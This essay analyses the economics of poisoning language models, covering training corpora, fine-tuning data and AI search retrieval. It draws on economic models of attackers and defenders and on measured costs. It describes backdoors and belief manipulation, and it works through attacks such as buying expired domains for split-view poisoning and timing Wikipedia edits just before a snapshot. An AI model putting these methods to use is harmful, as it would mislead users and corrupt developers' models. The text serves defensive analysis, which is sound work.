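# What It Costs to Influence a Language Model, from Web Crawl to Retrieval

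## The stages at which outsiders can influence a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the public web, and many then connect it to a search engine so that it can look up pages while it answers. Strangers write most of this material, so anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or contribute to a dataset has some chance, usually a very small one, of changing what the model later produces. That chance began to look less remote in October 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two British institutes reported that 250 malicious documents could implant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

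Poison is content that an outsider places to change what a model says or does. An attacker can poison the first training corpus, the later training data or the collection of documents that a system searches (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The cost differs among the three because different people guard each one.

### From a web page to a training corpus

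Maya runs a small camping website. One of her pages compares gas stoves and has a comment box that anyone can use. A visitor who sells Tarnwick stoves comments that the Tarnwick is the safest choice in high wind.

The seller's comment is poison, and getting it onto Maya's page is a placement, meaning one successful act of putting attacker-written content on a page or in a dataset. The same words would not be poison if a contented camper had written them in good faith, so software that inspects only the text cannot tell the difference. Maya has the most power at this stage because she can close the comment box, require accounts or delete what she dislikes. The seller can write only the few lines she allows, though an outsider with his own website would control the whole page.

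The next stage is the crawl, in which a program follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. The best-known public archive belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl, whose October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl regularly adds new pages. Its crawl of 2 to 18 June 2026 collected 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, according to *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Large developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's crawler GPTBot among its sources, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and ClaudeBot.

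Maya can ask crawlers to stay away through a small file called robots.txt, but the seller has no say in whether one visits. Even if one does, the archive may not include his comment. Common Crawl saves the raw page that the server sends without running its scripts, so it misses any text that appears only after a browser runs them.

The developer then turns the saved page into plain text. Extraction software throws away menus, buttons and other furniture, and the choice of tool helps decide whether reader comments go with them. Filtering follows. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, set out the steps for Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus:

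- Simple rules drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
- A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier puts the probability of English above 0.65 and the text contains at least two very common English words.
- A quality classifier gives the page a score, and the page must beat a threshold that depends on its topic.
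- Deduplication removes near-copies.

All of these steps apply to whole documents, so the seller's comment is kept or removed along with Maya's review. If she writes well, both get through. Some developers add a step in which another model rewrites the text. The seller's exact words may then disappear, and his influence depends on whether the new version keeps his claim about the stove.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe the division of power for people who run poisoning sites: the operator controls only what the site serves, and the corpus builder controls crawling, extraction, filtering, deduplication and admission. So an outsider plays the odds. The inclusion probability is the chance that an attempted placement ends up in the final training corpus, and Graf and colleagues break it into three factors:

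$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

To enter the corpus, an outsider's text must get onto a page, survive crawling and extraction, and get past the filters. The probability *p* that it does all three is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. With invented values of one in twenty, one in two and one in ten, *p* is one in 400. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus must make about *n*/*p* attempts, or about 400 per document in this example.

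### Inside the developer's walls

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The developer runs the whole corpus through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the two models above, while the stove comment might be twenty tokens long. Outsiders can't intervene during pretraining, so they can influence it only through text that entered the corpus earlier.

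He needs a sufficient dose, which is the amount of poison a model must train on before its behaviour changes, counted in documents or as a share of tokens. If the model begins to recommend Tarnwick more often only after training on a thousand such comments, the dose is a thousand documents. Poisoning that moves a model's ordinary answers towards a claim or brand is called belief manipulation. When a camper asks which stove to buy, in whatever words, the model answers Tarnwick more often than it otherwise would have.

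A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is in the prompt. A model with a backdoor might write good English until somebody includes a particular nonsense word, and then produce gibberish. Testers who never type the word see nothing wrong. Belief manipulation has no trigger, so its effect is visible in every relevant answer, and it has to compete with all the other text about stoves in the corpus.

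Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, people's judgements of rival answers, and practice tasks. More people handle this material. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data, in some cases with experienced professionals, that it obtains private datasets from third parties, and that it may train on ChatGPT and Codex sessions where users' settings allow. Anthropic lists specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can publish code or data, along with chats from users who press a feedback button or opt in. Neither company says which phase of training each source is used in, though material of this kind is typical of fine-tuning. The contractor, the host of the dataset and, finally, the developer can each keep material out. The seller couldn't reach this stage through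 Maya's comment box and would need to place material in a public dataset, a contractor's work or user feedback.

At deployment, the developer puts the model into a product, writes its standing instructions, connects it to tools and monitors it for problems. A web author can influence almost none of this. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the victim uses its own procedure to train on bad data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Model poisoning requires far more access than a web author has.

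Deployment also determines an attack's reach, meaning the number of answers or users it affects. The same bias matters little in a model that forty hobbyists have downloaded, but in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users it could lead many people to buy Tarnwick stoves.

### Retrieval

Maya's page can also get into an answer without any training, through retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them. AI search is a consumer service that retrieves web pages and writes an answer citing them. If somebody asks about stoves for a windy campsite, the service can fetch Maya's review, and the model then receives the seller's comment along with it. Fendley and colleagues reserve the word "poisoning" for attacks on training and fine-tuning. Using the word for attacks on retrieval as well makes more sense when counting costs, since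 a single comment can work by both routes.

The operator of the search index decides which pages the model can retrieve. Google tells site owners that the AI features in its search engine rely on its ordinary ranking systems and can show a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet. These features may also run several related searches for one question. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to further searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A page can therefore contribute to the answer to a question its author did not anticipate. Google's spam policy forbids producing pages for every variation of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

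Site owners can set separate rules for training and search. OpenAI documents one crawler for training (GPTBot), another for its search results (OAI-SearchBot), and an agent that opens pages when needed to answer a user's question (ChatGPT-User). Maya could block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot. Her robots.txt file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user triggers its visits.

The two routes differ most in duration, which is how long the effect lasts before deletion, re-indexing or retraining removes it. If Maya deletes the comment, it drops out of AI search once the index updates, but a model that has already trained on it is unaffected. An operator can also block a whole domain. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research lab of the Atlantic Council, contrasts this with removing content after training, which the lab thinks takes a full and very expensive retrain.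 That may be too pessimistic, since later fine-tuning can weaken an effect and developers replace their models fairly often.

Influence through training also takes longer to start. GPTBot's collection for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May 2026, and the model reached the European market on 3 September. A comment that Maya's visitor posted in June would have missed that crawl, though OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for any of the model's data.

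### Four attackers

The stove seller wants sales, so an attack is worth funding only while the extra profit exceeds the cost. What he does resembles generative engine optimisation (GEO), a respectable trade that tries to make clients appear in AI-written answers, often for a fee. Common Crawl itself offers a free guide for people in that trade. Much of GEO is ordinary publicity, but the line between publicity and poisoning is blurred, and a seller may cross it without feeling that he has attacked anybody.

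Fraud can be profitable even if it reaches few people for a short time, because a fraudster needs only a small number of victims. Gizmodo describes scammers who seed the web with fake customer-service numbers, which AI systems then repeat to people looking for help. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports on chatbots that show shoppers sites impersonating real retailers. Some of those sites may exist only to catch users of ordinary search engines, so their appearance in an answer does not prove that anyone was targeting a chatbot. Fraud works best in a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable content, such as the phone number of a small firm that has never published one.

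State propaganda operations do not have to earn their money back. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly aims to influence language models' answers. That is an inference about motive, and the articles' presence in a web archive does not prove that any model trained on them. Still, an organisation on this scale can accept a low chance of success for each page and wait years for a result.

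Saboteurs want the model to fail. Zhang and colleagues study online communities that oppose AI, some of whose members run crawler traps, which waste a crawler's time and the collector's resources in an endless maze of generated pages. Other members run services that feed crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors, to lower the quality of the data. Neither method brings in revenue, and both require only volunteers' time and some server space. A saboteur may be content with making scraped data a little less trustworthy for everybody.

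### Shares, counts and dollars

Suppose a corpus holds ten billion documents and an attack requires poisoning one in every million. The attacker needs 10,000 poisoned documents, or 20,000 if the developer doubles the corpus. But if the attack requires a fixed count of 10,000, doubling the corpus doesn't change the number the attacker needs. Anthropic objects to experiments that assume a fixed percentage, because at the scale of a large model they imply volumes of poison that no real attacker would produce. Anthropic also concedes that a count is an imperfect measure, because documents vary in length and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

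Estimating the cost of influence requires a price per attempt as well as the document count and the share of the corpus. The count determines the amount of work, and the price converts that work into money. At the hypothetical inclusion probability of one in 400, getting 10,000 documents into the corpus takes four million attempts. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the total is $4,000, which a stove company could afford. At a dollar per attempt, it is $4 million, which only governments and fraudsters very confident of a return would spend. The estimate also needs the share because some experiments report their doses only as a fraction of tokens, and those results can't be applied to a corpus of another size without it.

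### Defence and openness

Defenders can spend money at every stage: on Maya's comment box, the crawler, the filters, the vetting of contractors and the search index. To find where a dollar protects most, they can compare the protection per dollar of each defence, which is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the defence, including the value of lost data and lost model quality. Stripping every reader comment from the web data would be cheap to run and would stop the stove seller, but it would also discard a lot of good advice from people who know about stoves.

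Publishing the details of the pipeline can help both attackers and defenders, and it is unclear which it helps more. Builders of open corpora release their sources and filtering tools, so attackers can study the filters they have to pass, and others can study them to repair them. DFRLab could look for propaganda in Common Crawl because the archive is public. Companies with closed data reveal much less, even under the European Union's AI Act. AIAL, a Dublin research group, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that the published summaries mention none of the data sources now in litigation. Anthropic argues that publicity about poisoning favours defenders on the whole, because attackers must commit to their documents first and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Graf and colleagues worry about developers who publish everything,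 but leave open how much an attacker could gain from it.

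## Economic models of attackers and defenders

### When an attack pays

Economic models of security treat attackers and defenders as people who compare costs with benefits. An attacker who wants money should try to influence a model only if

$$w \times A \times q > C$$

Here *w* is what one affected answer is worth to the attacker, *A* is the number of answers a successful attack would affect, *q* is the probability of success, and *C* is the total cost.

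Suppose the stove seller makes $20 on each Tarnwick, and one in 200 people who see the model recommend it buys one they wouldn't have bought otherwise. Then *w* is ten cents, the $20 averaged over all 200 people. *A* is the attack's reach, which grows with its duration. If campers ask 5,000 relevant questions a month and the effect lasts ten months, *A* is 50,000. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the campaign is worth $500 to the seller, and he should spend less than that.

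The probability *q* covers different events on the two routes. An attack through training works only if the full dose of text enters the corpus and the effect survives later fine-tuning. An attack through retrieval works only if the service indexes the page, fetches it for the right question and relies on it. *C* includes failed attempts, the search for topics where the attack could work, and whatever it takes to turn a changed answer into money. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that all of these must be counted, and that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. For example, banks can reverse transfers, so password thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers.

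An attack can lose money even when each success earns far more than it cost to plant, because the attacker also pays for the failures. Suppose a fraudster plants fake customer-service numbers for 10,000 small firms at $3 each, and the trick works for one firm in a hundred. For each of those 100 firms, forty people ask an AI service for the number, and he makes an average of $5 per answer, or $200 per firm. He earns $20,000 but has spent $30,000. If he had known which 100 firms would work, he would have spent $300.

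Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use this reasoning to explain why most careless people on the Internet come to no harm. They cite estimates that fewer than 5% of users lose control of an account in a year, although far more than 5% have terrible passwords. An attacker who works in bulk can't pick out the good targets beforehand, so he pays to attack all *N* people and collects only from a few:

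$$U = (1-f)\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i g_i - C(N)$$

An attacker's profit *U* depends on the chance *q<sub>i</sub>* that person *i* succumbs, the gain *g<sub>i</sub>* if so, and the chance *f* that somebody else, such as a bank, stops the fraud. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they will all find the same account, so if it holds $100, each can expect $1 per million people attacked.

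Poisoners can also compete with each other. If five stove makers all flood the same topic with poisoned text, the model can't rank all their stoves as the safest, so each maker's expected gain shrinks.

Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, as with spam. Poisoning a model scales easily to a larger audience, because another million readers cost the attacker nothing, but it may not scale to more placements, since each one can require a separate page, account or piece of writing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who must work on victims one by one need to find and recognise victims worth much more than average. A seller who pays for every placement should likewise concentrate on questions that lead to expensive purchases.

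All of this applies to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley leave out revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame. For propagandists and saboteurs, the condition is closer to a budget limit, because they can change only as many answers as their money and time allow.

### How much a defender should spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of the defender's problem in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it. A system has vulnerability *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds given the protection already in place. The owner can spend a further amount *z*, which lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). Gordon and Loeb assume three things about this function:

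- An invulnerable system stays invulnerable, so *S*(*z*, 0) = 0.
- Spending nothing changes nothing, so *S*(0, *v*) = *v*.
- More spending always lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack comes at all. The expected loss without further spending is then *vL*, and the net benefit of spending *z* is

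$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z$$

The owner maximises this by spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, with *S<sub>z</sub>* for the rate at which *S* changes with *z*, the first-order condition is

$$-S_z(z^*,v)\,L = 1$$

Suppose a developer would lose $1 million (*L*) from a successful poisoning, the chance of one is 40%, and every $70,000 spent on filtering halves that chance. Going from 40% to 20% cuts the expected loss by $200,000, and going from 20% to 10% cuts it by another $100,000. A third halving would cut it by only $50,000 and cost $70,000. The developer should therefore stop at about $139,000, just short of the second halving.

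That is 35% of the $400,000 expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of *S*, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. The families are

$$S_I = \frac{v}{(az+1)^b}, \qquad S_{II} = v^{az+1}$$

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that describe how effective spending is. The filtering example belongs to the second family, in which equal amounts of spending remove equal proportions of the remaining risk. To see where the ceiling comes from, write *k* for −*a* ln *v*, so that *S<sub>II</sub>* = *ve*<sup>−*kz*</sup>. The first-order condition becomes *kvLe*<sup>−*kz\**</sup> = 1. Solving it for *vL* and dividing *z\** by the result gives

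$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = kz^*e^{-kz^*} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

because *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup> is never larger than 1/*e*, its value at *x* = 1. For the first family, write *u* for *az\** + 1. The same steps give

$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{b(u-1)}{u^{b+1}} \le \left(\frac{b}{b+1}\right)^{b+1} < \frac{1}{e}$$

with the largest value at *u* = 1 + 1/*b*. If *b* is 1, the ceiling is only 25%, and it climbs towards 37% as *b* grows.

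Later proofs extended the rule to every *S* that is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some defences don't meet this condition. For example, if a $60,000 filter is useless until it is finished and then eliminates an expected loss of $100,000, the developer should buy it even though its price is above the ceiling.

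The model also covers only a one-time decision. Callegaro and colleagues let attacks cluster, with each attack making another more likely for a while, and let protection decay as technology changes. In their simulations, an owner who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does considerably better than one who follows a fixed plan. Poisoning might cluster if sellers copy a trick that has worked for a competitor. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, objects that Gordon and Loeb take vulnerability as given, whereas a firm changes its own vulnerability when it decides how widely to deploy AI. A developer changes its vulnerability when it connects its model to live web search.

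### When the attacker responds

Nothing the defender does in Gordon and Loeb's model affects how often attackers try. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who reacts, borrowing from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender moves first and brings the success probability of a single attempt down to *s*. The attacker then chooses a number of attempts *y*, each costing *c*, to maximise

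$$G\left[1-(1-s)^y\right] - cy$$

where *G* is his gain if at least one attempt succeeds. He makes no attempt at all if *s* is at or below

$$s_P = 1 - e^{-c/G}$$

which is roughly *c*/*G* when the gain is much larger than the cost of an attempt. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that gets the defender to this point the price of deterrence.

In one example, the attacker would gain $100,000 from a successful attack, the defender would lose the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker gives up if *s*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 9.5%. As *s* rises above that level, he makes more attempts at first and then fewer. If *s* is 75%, he makes about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions) and succeeds 93% of the time. If the defender reduces *s* to 24%, the attacker makes 3.7 attempts and still succeeds 63% of the time. Cutting *s* by about two thirds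 therefore reduces his overall chance of success by only about a third.

Partial protection can therefore be a poor investment, and the best policy often jumps between spending nothing and paying for full deterrence. With a starting vulnerability of 75% and the second family of *S*, deterrence costs about $72,000 in this example, while doing nothing brings an expected loss of $93,000, so the defender should pay for deterrence. Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends about $27,000 for the same vulnerability and loss. Their ceiling on spending fails here because the last dollars spent before the attacker gives up reduce risk more than the first dollars do. At a starting vulnerability of about 80%, deterrence costs as much as the expected loss, and the best policy switches to spending nothing. In other examples, the defender does best with partial protection over some range of vulnerabilities.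 Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending can approach the entire potential loss.

Poisoners can respond in the same way, by making more attempts. At an inclusion probability of one in 400 and a tenth of a cent per attempt, getting 10,000 poisoned documents included costs $4,000. A filter that halves the inclusion probability raises the cost to $8,000. If the attack is worth $50,000 to a stove company, the company will still go ahead. To deter the company, the filter would have to reduce the inclusion probability to below one in 5,000.

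In the two-sided model, the attacker knows more than most poisoners do. He knows *s* before he starts, and the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains. A seller who writes comments for a closed corpus doesn't know his odds and may never find out whether he succeeded. This uncertainty might deter him, or he might waste money on a hopeless attempt that threatens no one. Ebel and Mitra raise the possibility that each side could spread false estimates of gains and losses to push the other into bad decisions, but they leave the question open.

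### Stages with different owners

Both models assume a single defender, whereas the path from Maya's comment box to an answer has several. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which separate people's efforts can combine:

- **Total effort:** reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.
- **Weakest link:** it depends on the smallest effort.
- **Best shot:** it depends on the largest.

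For two owners with efforts *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the combined effort *F* is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) or max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>). The system works with probability *P*(*F*). Owner *i*, who gains *b<sub>i</sub>* if it works and pays *c<sub>i</sub>* per unit of effort, maximises

$$P(F)\,b_i - c_i x_i$$

Under total effort, an owner keeps working until his marginal benefit equals his marginal cost, or *P*′(*F*)*b<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>*. Two owners with different ratios of benefit to cost can't both satisfy that equation, so the one with the higher ratio does all the work and the other free rides. Even the one who works does too little, because he considers only his own benefit, while the best level for society depends on the sum *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>. Under weakest link, nobody gains from being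 more careful than the least careful owner. Under best shot, one owner's effort makes everyone else's redundant.

Total effort is the closest fit for any single route into a language model. The inclusion probability is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so halving any one of those chances halves it, whether Maya or the developer does the work. If one stage could detect poison with certainty, best shot would fit instead, but a filter that has only the text to go on can't do this.

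Taken together, the routes look more like a weakest-link problem. A developer might clean its training corpus thoroughly but neglect its search index, and an attacker who only wants to change answers would then use the index.

The many websites at the start of the pipeline are harder to classify. Florêncio and Herley argue that a bulk attacker faces the combined efforts of everyone he attacks, so a careless person escapes if enough others are careful to make the whole attack unprofitable. Maya's neglected comment box might stay clean for this reason. But how much other people's moderation protects her depends on how many placements a seller needs. A seller who needs 10,000 has to get past many moderators, but one who needs 250, the number in Anthropic's experiment, might find enough abandoned comment boxes that careful owners elsewhere would hardly affect him.

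Shared sources such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia suffer most from free riding. Suppose a check at Common Crawl would cost $500,000 a year and save each of ten developers $100,000. Together they would save $1 million, but none would save enough to pay for the check alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. Common Crawl has little reason to pay either, since it is a nonprofit archive and loses no customers when a chatbot gives a bad recommendation. Wikipedia's volunteers protect articles for readers and have no particular reason to work extra hours for the companies that train on the text. An attacker gains from every model that uses the source, so he can justify spending more to manipulate it than any one developer would spend to protect it.

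This prediction is based on incentives, and the actual shortfall may be smaller. If one developer stood to lose $600,000, it would pay for the check by itself and the others would benefit. Developers can also filter their own copies, although ten developers would then pay for ten filters. A cleaner archive would also be less useful to some researchers, since DFRLab could find propaganda in Common Crawl only because Common Crawl had kept it.

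### Two sellers and an AI search service

Competition can push sellers into attacks that leave all of them worse off. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers of interchangeable products who each decide in every period whether to manipulate an AI search service's ranking. In Hu's terms, a seller who refrains "cooperates". The market is worth 1 in each period. An attack costs a fraction *c* of that value and succeeds with probability *p* (which no longer denotes the inclusion probability). If both sellers' attacks succeed, the answers get worse, users lose trust, and the market shrinks to a fraction *β* of its value.

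The payoffs to one seller are:

- $R = \frac{1}{2}$ if neither attacks, since they split the market.
- $T = p + \frac{1-p}{2} - c$ if only he attacks. He takes the whole market if he succeeds and half if he fails, and pays *c* either way.
- $S = \frac{1-p}{2}$ if only his rival attacks. He keeps his half only when the rival fails.
- $Q = \frac{\beta p^2}{2} + p(1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - c$ if both attack. The terms cover the cases where both succeed, where only he succeeds, and where both fail.

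Suppose the seller of Tarnwick stoves has one rival. An attack has a 60% chance of success (*p* = 0.6) and costs 5% of the market's value (*c* = 0.05). If both sellers' attacks succeed, the market keeps 80% of its value (*β* = 0.8).

| | Rival cooperates | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | *R* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.2 |
| **Seller attacks** | *T* = 0.75 | *Q* = 0.414 |

Attacking a cooperator changes a seller's payoff by

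$$T - R = \frac{p}{2} - c$$

so it pays whenever *p*/2 exceeds *c*. This is the attacker's profit condition again, with half the market as the prize. Here the gain is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Attacking also pays against a rival who attacks, because 0.414 is more than 0.2. Each seller does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, and both end up with 0.414 when they could have had 0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the 0.172 that the pair lose, 0.1 goes on the attacks themselves and 0.072 disappears because the answers are worse.

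Sellers who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish the other later. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. If each seller cooperates until the other attacks and then attacks for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger, cooperation lasts when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-Q} = \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

In the example, the sellers must value next period's dollar at 74 cents or more under grim trigger. Under tit for tat, in which a seller answers one attack with one attack, the threshold is 1 − 2*c*/*p*, or 83 cents. If sellers pay the cost of attacking only once, perhaps for reusable software, the grim-trigger threshold rises to 87 cents because a long series of attacks costs less.

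Most established firms value next month's profit at far more than 87 cents on the dollar, which is enough for peace in the model if a period lasts a month. But the model assumes that each seller sees what the other did as soon as the period ends, so if Tarnwick's rival needs a year to notice what Tarnwick did, the relevant period is a year. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and that such noisy signals would make it harder to keep the peace. The peace also ends if either seller is tempted enough to break it, and a fraudster who plans to vanish next week has almost no interest in next week's profit.

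Better defences can make attacks more likely. With *δ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.005, sellers don't attack each other if attacks succeed 60% of the time, because mutual attacks would wreck the market. If the search service improves its defences and the success rate drops to 20%, mutual attacks would do less damage, so attacking becomes worthwhile. Hu also considers attackers who can choose any success rate up to a cap, and describes "futile defense regions" where lowering the cap has no effect. With these numbers, the attacker prefers a rate of about 21%, so lowering the cap from 60% to 30% changes nothing, and the cap must fall to about 6% before the attacker cooperates.

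I would trust the warning about a shared success rate more than the one about caps.

The argument about caps assumes that the two sellers always have the same success rate, so a seller who picks a stronger attack also faces a stronger one. If he could improve his own attack at no extra cost and without improving his rival's, he would always want the highest success rate he could get, and lowering the cap would hurt him.

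Hu also extends the game to many sellers and finds that, when there are many attackers, each gains less and cooperation becomes easier to sustain. The direction of these effects is plausible and agrees with Florêncio and Herley's point about attackers who collide. The formulas are less convincing because they assign every attacker the payoff of a successful one, and with two sellers they do not reproduce the original value of *Q*.

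Hu advises search services to raise *c* and make a good reputation worth keeping, instead of relying on a lower *p* alone. Demoting pages caught in a manipulation war would also help, because it makes the war less profitable for both sides.

### The missing numbers

All of these models depend on inputs that must be estimated separately. Hu tries to estimate *p* from published experiments, in which some direct attacks succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, while attacks from external web pages succeeded in at most about 25%. Hu estimates *c* by dividing computing bills of roughly $15, $50 and $450, taken from one set of experiments, by a profit of between $1,000 and $100,000 on the relevant searches. The result ranges from 0.00015 to 0.45, a factor of 3,000. At a success rate of 25%, attacking a cooperator pays if *c* is below 0.125, so the estimate is consistent with either a clear gain or a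 clear loss. Computing bills also leave out staff time and the risk that a search service removes the seller's site. The prices that GEO agencies charge may be a better guide.

The defender's loss is even harder to estimate. Ebel and Mitra chose their $100,000 for illustration. When a model recommends the wrong stove, the camper and the rival manufacturer bear most of the harm, and the developer may lose nothing unless a newspaper finds out. A developer that counts only its own loss will spend less than is best for society, even if it follows Gordon and Loeb's formula exactly. The shape of *S*, which describes how quickly spending on filters reduces successful poisoning, is also a guess.

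Errors in these inputs can reverse the advice. The developer with a 40% chance of losing $1 million should spend about $139,000 on filtering. If the true loss is $100,000, the first halving of the risk reduces the expected loss by $20,000 but costs $70,000, so the developer should spend nothing.

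## Measurements of how web content enters training data

Researchers have measured the price of controlling a piece of web content and the chance that the content gets into a training set, two of the inputs that the economic models leave open. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first dollar estimates. Carlini and colleagues asked whether someone with little money or skill could alter training data, whereas most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter it and studied the effects.

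### Expired domains

Some datasets, such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, contain links to images on the web instead of the images themselves, partly because of copyright and storage costs. These two each hold hundreds of millions of links with captions, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. To train on them, developers have to download each image from the site that hosts it, perhaps years after the dataset's makers compiled the list.

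If one of the links leads to Maya's photograph of a gas stove and she forgets to renew her domain name, a stranger can buy the domain and put another picture at the same address. The makers of the dataset saw Maya's stove, but everyone who downloads the images from then on gets the stranger's picture. This attack is called split-view poisoning. The stranger can't change the caption, which is part of the list, or affect people who downloaded the images before he bought the domain.

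In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and ranked the expired ones that were for sale by images per dollar. They found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. An earlier version of the paper gives the same range for $10,000, so the $60 figure is safer to quote.

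Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of their domains had lapsed, but new datasets were also vulnerable. The makers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its links, so on the day it was released, 0.15% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $10,000.

The attack is worth $60 only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for six months, without serving any images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. This excluded ordinary crawlers. More than 800 downloads met the test, and an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned all of them. It is unknown how many of these downloads led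 to a model that anybody uses.

They also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, for which they had the originals, the only real match belonged to a domain squatter who returned an advertisement for every image. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images. Nobody seems to have carried out this cheap attack, perhaps because, as Herley argues, access is hard to turn into money.

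These domain prices apply to image-text datasets, not to text corpora that developers distribute as fixed snapshots. FineWeb, a large open corpus of web text, and Dolma 3 contain the text itself, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change them.

The buyer of an expired domain may still influence later crawls. Common Crawl's crawler may return to the domain and save whatever the new owner has put there, and no moderator reviews it. Carlini and colleagues spent 84 cents searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for expired domains. But the new owner must keep paying for the domain until the crawler visits, and the page must then pass the filters. The crawler may not visit often. Of the domains they bought, one received more than 90% of Common Crawl's recorded visits, although their sites returned errors, which may have reduced the number of visits.

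### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia asks people who want its text in bulk to download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would rarely be in a snapshot. Frontrunning means making the edit just before the snapshot program copies the article. The snapshot then keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the live page.

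Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues used public records to estimate when the snapshot program had copied each article and how quickly volunteers had reverted bad edits over 18 months. An attacker's edit misses the snapshot if it is made too late, and may be reverted before the snapshot if it is made too early. Allowing for both risks, they estimated that about 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

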